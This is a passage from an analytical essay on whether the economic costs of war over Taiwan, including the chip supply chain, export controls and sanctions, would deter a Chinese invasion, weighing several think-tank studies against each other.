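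Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) describes plans for at least six fabs, along with packaging plants and a research centre. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwan's technology companies also promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States in return for lower American tariffs.

The missing step is packaging, which joins a processor to the memory chips it needs to make a usable product. James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that in July 2026 the Arizona fab was making processors for Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, but every one still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If a war had begun that month, the fab could have kept making processors, but Arizona would have had no way to package them. The fab also depends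 on Taiwan for research, because TSMC still develops its new manufacturing processes mainly there.

TSMC's Arizona plants strengthen the brief's claim that the company's overseas operations might survive the loss of Taiwan, which was largely speculation in 2022. They also make the near-monopoly less likely, since customers will be able to place orders elsewhere, though for now only a fraction of them. As more chipmaking moves out of Taiwan, China would gain less in AI by cutting the island off. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States would become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, and warned that a government that wanted to slow American AI would have a reason to act before the new plants were ready.

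### China's own chips and American export rules

China's relative position also depends on how many AI chips it can make without Taiwan. Huawei plans to release two new ones in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). They still trail Nvidia's best, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes, so Huawei compensates by linking more of them together. It has shipped over 1,000 such systems to more than 370 customers, and it says its largest clusters can support up to a million processors. This method works only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough, and it requires many chips, which Chinese fabs struggle to produce without the best chipmaking machines.

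Huawei's progress supports the relative-loss argument because Huawei's chips would still be available after Taiwan's fabs stopped. It would be much less help in running a captured TSMC, which would need ASML's machines no matter how good Huawei's designs were.

The United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but it has relaxed these controls since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is less advanced than Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in January allowing case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips. By June, according to Pham and Scholten, about ten Chinese companies had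 clearance to buy the H200, including large ones such as Tencent and ByteDance.

Other chips have reached China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to congressional investigators that some of the company's chips ended up there but maintained that Nvidia had not known, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). At a hearing on 3 December, senators questioned him about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

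These sales, legal or not, weaken the relative-loss argument. TSMC makes the H200, so a Chinese company that builds its data centres around the chip would lose more if Taiwan's fabs stopped. Chinese AI would still lose less than American AI, but the gap would be narrower than under a strict ban. The policy changes also make it a little harder to believe that Washington would keep chip technology from China for years after a war, although a war would change American politics far more than a trade summit does.

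Pham and Scholten think broad controls are a mistake because forcing China to replace foreign technology now reduces what it would lose in a war later. Pham and Scholten would restrict only technologies with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting the restrictions. They concede that this advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an attack soon might reasonably prefer to keep China's AI as far behind as possible, since each H200 that makes a Chinese company more dependent on TSMC also adds to the computing power China would have when the war began.

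## Does showing China the costs help to deter an attack?

Blanchette and DiPippo think Beijing probably understands, in broad terms, how much an invasion would cost. But they see Xi as increasingly isolated and his policymakers as prone to groupthink, so they do not count on Chinese leaders to keep weighing costs and benefits soundly. They end the brief by arguing that the United States must find "direct and clear ways" to tell Xi himself what he would face.

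The CSIS brief gives one example of how bad information might reach Xi. China's planners would probably base their plans for an occupation on optimistic assumptions, partly because experts would hesitate to report that Taiwan's people sincerely oppose unification. Planners who leave out this opposition will also underestimate how many police and soldiers the island would need. The brief does not explain who should deliver the American message, or why Xi should believe it. He knows that Washington wants to keep him out of Taiwan regardless of the true costs, so he has reason to suspect exaggeration.

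### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment means convincing the attacker that even a successful attack would do it more harm than good. The brief assumes that the PLA wins, so its argument is about punishment.

A simple inequality shows how the two differ. Suppose that a leader attacks only if:

p × G − C > S

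Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of controlling Taiwan, C is the expected cost of the war, and S is the value of leaving things as they are. Denial lowers p, for example by giving Taiwan more anti-ship missiles. Punishment raises C. Blanchette and DiPippo in effect assume that an invasion would succeed (p = 1) and argue that C is still too high. Other governments can also raise S by making peace more attractive to Beijing. No leader decides by formula, and deterrence depends on the leader's own estimates of these quantities, which may be badly wrong.

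Sisson (2022) argued for deterrence by punishment in *Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial*, a Brookings Institution paper published six months before the brief. The paper points out that if denial fails, the United States is immediately at war with a nuclear-armed country, whereas a president can still choose whether to fight if punishment fails. The sanctions that follow would also at least show other states that aggression is expensive. Sisson wants the United States to work out in advance which financial sanctions, export controls and energy restrictions it could impose with its allies. Arms sales to Taiwan also fit this strategy, because China would lose more in taking a better-defended island, even if it eventually succeeded.

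Sisson supports the argument by counting more than 80 times between 1991 and 2018 when the United States used its military to deter other states. In 35 of those cases it feared an attack on territory, and in 32 of the 35 the other side did not attack. The size of the American force nearby made no significant difference.

This record is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the 32 may never have intended to attack. The cases also come from a period when, as Metz and Sand (2023) observe in *Defending Taiwan*, American forces were superior to any others in the world. Washington could carry out a threat with few losses then, but it would suffer far more against China. Sisson also warns that leaders misjudge military power, so they may attack even when denial should have worked. But a leader who misjudges how the fighting will go will probably also misjudge how much the war will harm the country.

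Sisson favors punishment partly because the United States could stay out of the fighting. But Blanchette and DiPippo expect severe sanctions only if American forces are fighting. A president who followed Sisson's strategy and kept those forces out of combat would therefore give up much of the punishment that the brief describes.

### Who has taken up the brief?

The clearest use of the brief by others is in ChinaTalk, where Welch and Schneider published annotated excerpts and the interview with its authors. Much of the research on deterring China makes similar arguments without citing the brief.

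Metz and Sand, for instance, wrote an article about the costs of a war over Taiwan, mainly those to the United States, and none of their 55 notes cites the brief. In March, Brookings (2026) published a paper on American policy toward Taiwan that comes closer to Blanchette and DiPippo's reasoning. It argues that China's leaders have a compelling reason not to use force as long as China keeps gaining from world trade and the United States can credibly threaten to limit those gains. Blanchette commented on a draft and may have influenced the paper in conversation, but its notes cite a later study of his on Beijing's timeline, not the brief.

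For economic damage, both works instead cite Rhodium Group, as does *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era*, a task force report from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American research organisation. Rhodium published its estimate a month after the brief and gave a total, which is easier to quote than a scenario. Brookings misquotes it, giving about $2 trillion as the cost to the United States, although Rhodium was measuring economic activity at risk worldwide.

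### Would Beijing accept the costs?

Chinese leaders may want Taiwan enough to accept almost any loss. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* makes this argument against the silicon shield. China wanted unification long before Taiwan made chips, and keeping unification possible matters more to it than the economic damage. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack regardless of the economic consequences. A declaration would make S in the inequality collapse, because waiting would no longer lead to unification.

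The objection is convincing for that case but weaker for an unprovoked invasion. CFR itself accepts that Taiwan's chip industry discourages the use of force by raising its cost. Brookings adds that the Communist Party has governed the mainland for 75 years without controlling Taiwan, and has prospered for the last 45 partly because it did not try to take the island. Deterrence can work even if the Party never gives up its goal, as long as it keeps deciding that now is a bad time to go to war.

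Beijing's statements are poor evidence of how much it would sacrifice. As Brookings points out, the Party gains from overstating its resolve and the losses it would accept, because a frightened Washington might abandon Taiwan without a fight.

The Brookings paper argues that threats work only alongside reassurance. It recommends that the United States make clear it would accept peaceful and voluntary unification. It favours arms sales and military training for Taiwan, but regards visits by senior American officials as symbolic gestures that make this assurance harder to believe. It holds that the status quo can last because Beijing can tolerate a self-governing Taiwan as long as unification remains possible.

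In *Deterrence Gap*, a study for the US Army War College, McKinney and Harris (2024) are much more pessimistic. They put the chance of an invasion within ten years toward the upper end of 51–80%, with moderate confidence. In a survey they cite, only 10% of specialists thought an invasion that soon was likely. They think both C and S have fallen. American export controls already deny China many of the advanced chips it would lose in a war, and slower growth gives its leaders less to protect by waiting.

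They also point to Chinese public opinion. In a 2013 survey, only 7% of respondents supported unification by force. Support was 53% in a 2019 telephone survey of nine large cities and 55% in an online survey in 2020 and 2021. Different researchers ran these surveys using different methods, so the size of the rise is uncertain. But leaders might find it harder to back down in a crisis if much of the public supports using force.

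The argument about falling costs is stronger for chips than for trade as a whole, and even for chips, the United States has since relaxed its controls. China ran a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, according to Brookings, so it still has a great deal to lose from closed ports and sanctions. McKinney and Harris's estimate also depends on their judgement of how Chinese leaders will react to several trends at once. They list nine developments that would count against their claims, including favourable Chinese assessments of the long-term balance of power and an American return to a stricter One China policy (recognising only the government in Beijing). They say that five or more of these developments would falsify their claims.

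### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Some of the costs in the brief, such as lost shipping and capital flight, would occur without any government deciding to impose them. Sanctions require such a decision, and because the governments imposing them would also suffer, Beijing might conclude that those governments would not follow through.

Schneider raised this with the authors in the interview. He could imagine a president, facing an instant recession, deciding that Taiwan was far away, had not tried very hard to defend itself and was not worth the trouble. Even if the G7 published a fifty-page sanctions plan, a leader would still have to carry it out.

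Metz and Sand show how large the American costs could be. Across the 24 runs of the CSIS wargame, the United States suffered an average of almost 7,000 casualties, including about 3,200 dead, in weeks of fighting. By comparison, 5,474 Americans were killed in twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. A long war might also require large tax increases. Between 1940 and 1942, the income tax rate of the median American household rose from 4% to 19%, and taxes still covered less than half of federal spending on the war.

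War with the United States would hurt China more than sanctions alone, but an American president would also have more reason to avoid carrying out a threat of war. With sanctions alone, Washington could spare the trade it needed most, as Europe did when it kept buying some Russian energy. Metz and Sand expect that if the United States stayed out, the naval fighting would remain close to Taiwan and probably end quickly. If it joined in, the fighting could spread to the South and East China Seas and disrupt far more shipping, which would raise the costs for both China and the United States.

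In the interview that Welch and Schneider published, Blanchette said that the United States and the rest of the G7 needed to build "credible signals of intent" so that China would believe they would impose sanctions, shun its market and move their capital elsewhere. He gave American bankers' assurances to Congress of their patriotism as an example of what would not work. A bank loses nothing by making such a promise. Cutting its lending to China now would be more convincing, but would leave it less lending to withdraw in a war.

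DiPippo answered doubts about American resolve by saying he expected the public to be furious once Americans were dying. That makes severe sanctions more believable after an attack on US forces, but it also weakens the case for economic deterrence, because Chinese leaders and citizens might react the same way. Economic threats would then be most effective before a war, while leaders on both sides were still weighing the consequences.

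The United States could try to remove the doubt by stationing troops in Taiwan or formally promising to defend it. McKinney and Harris think stationing troops there would break the understandings that have supported relations with Beijing for half a century, and would carry a high risk of war. Brookings expects a formal promise to provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, because Beijing would see it as permanently ruling out unification. Washington therefore cannot make its threat fully credible without undermining the reassurance that Beijing also needs.

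For this reason McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to do more of the deterring itself. They recommend sea mines, mobile missiles, plans to wreck its own ports and airports, and preparations for a long urban resistance. Taiwan's threat to defend itself is easier to believe than an ambiguous American one. They also want Taiwan to threaten to destroy its chip factories, but the head of Taiwan's intelligence service has said no such plans exist, since China could not run the factories anyway.

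However, Taiwan's resolve depends partly on America's. Brookings reports that Taiwanese people who expect American help are far more willing to support higher defence spending, longer conscription and other burdensome measures. Doubts about Washington could therefore weaken both the sanctions and Taiwan's resistance, which is one of the brief's core assumptions.

### Pressure short of war

China might also avoid most of the costs by seeking unification without an invasion. According to an essay in The Republic of Agora (2023), Xi probably prefers persuasion and coercion to an open attack, and American policy focuses too heavily on stopping an invasion. By preventing only an invasion, the United States may even make Xi more likely to succeed through persuasion or coercion.

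Blanchette and DiPippo study only an invasion, so they say little about coercion short of one. If the prospect of heavy losses from a war pushes Beijing toward military exercises, trade restrictions and political pressure, deterrence has worked in the narrow sense that China has not invaded, but Taiwan could still lose its autonomy gradually. According to Brookings, China has combined economic inducements with military threats since 2005, and its military activity near the island increased after Tsai Ing-wen, whose party Beijing distrusts, became president in 2016.

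Punishment is badly suited to this kind of pressure because it needs a recognisable trigger. An amphibious landing would be unmistakable, but a flight across the strait's median line is much less clear, and no government is likely to cut off China's largest banks over one more flight. McKinney and Harris note that the median line has no basis in international law. They would treat Taiwan's territorial limit, 12 nautical miles from its coast, as the boundary that matters.

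The cost argument applies least to small steps that Beijing can repeat or reverse. It still applies to a full blockade, which would be harder to disguise and, as Bloomberg's estimates suggest, much more expensive.

### Wars that leaders expected to be short

Even a well-informed leader facing a credible threat might attack. Blanchette conceded in the interview that there would be far fewer wars if states always considered the full cost, and said he saw no reason to think China was an exception. The brief also warns that major crises can change a country's priorities in ways that override economic logic.

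McKinney and Harris expect an invasion to follow a series of crises, perhaps set off by a provocative statement during an election in Taiwan or the United States. Chinese leaders might show restraint in the first crisis, anger nationalists at home, and then feel unable to back down in the second or third. National unity would replace economic development as the Party's main task, so threats to development would no longer deter it. They cite the Korean War and China's 1979 war with Vietnam as cases in which Chinese leaders did not put a careful count of casualties first.

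Metz and Sand conclude that high costs on both sides may strengthen deterrence but cannot guarantee it. They list wars that leaders expected to win quickly and did not, including the American Civil War, the First World War and the recent wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those leaders may have known that a long war would be ruinous, but they did not expect to fight one.

Blanchette and DiPippo warn Xi about what would follow a victory, and the German Marshall Fund's January 2026 study warns him about defeat. Neither warning is likely to sway him if he expects Taiwan to surrender within days and the United States to stay out. To change his mind, Washington and Taipei would first have to convince him that Taiwan would keep fighting. Taiwan's visible preparations for a long defence would probably do that better than another estimate of lost GDP.
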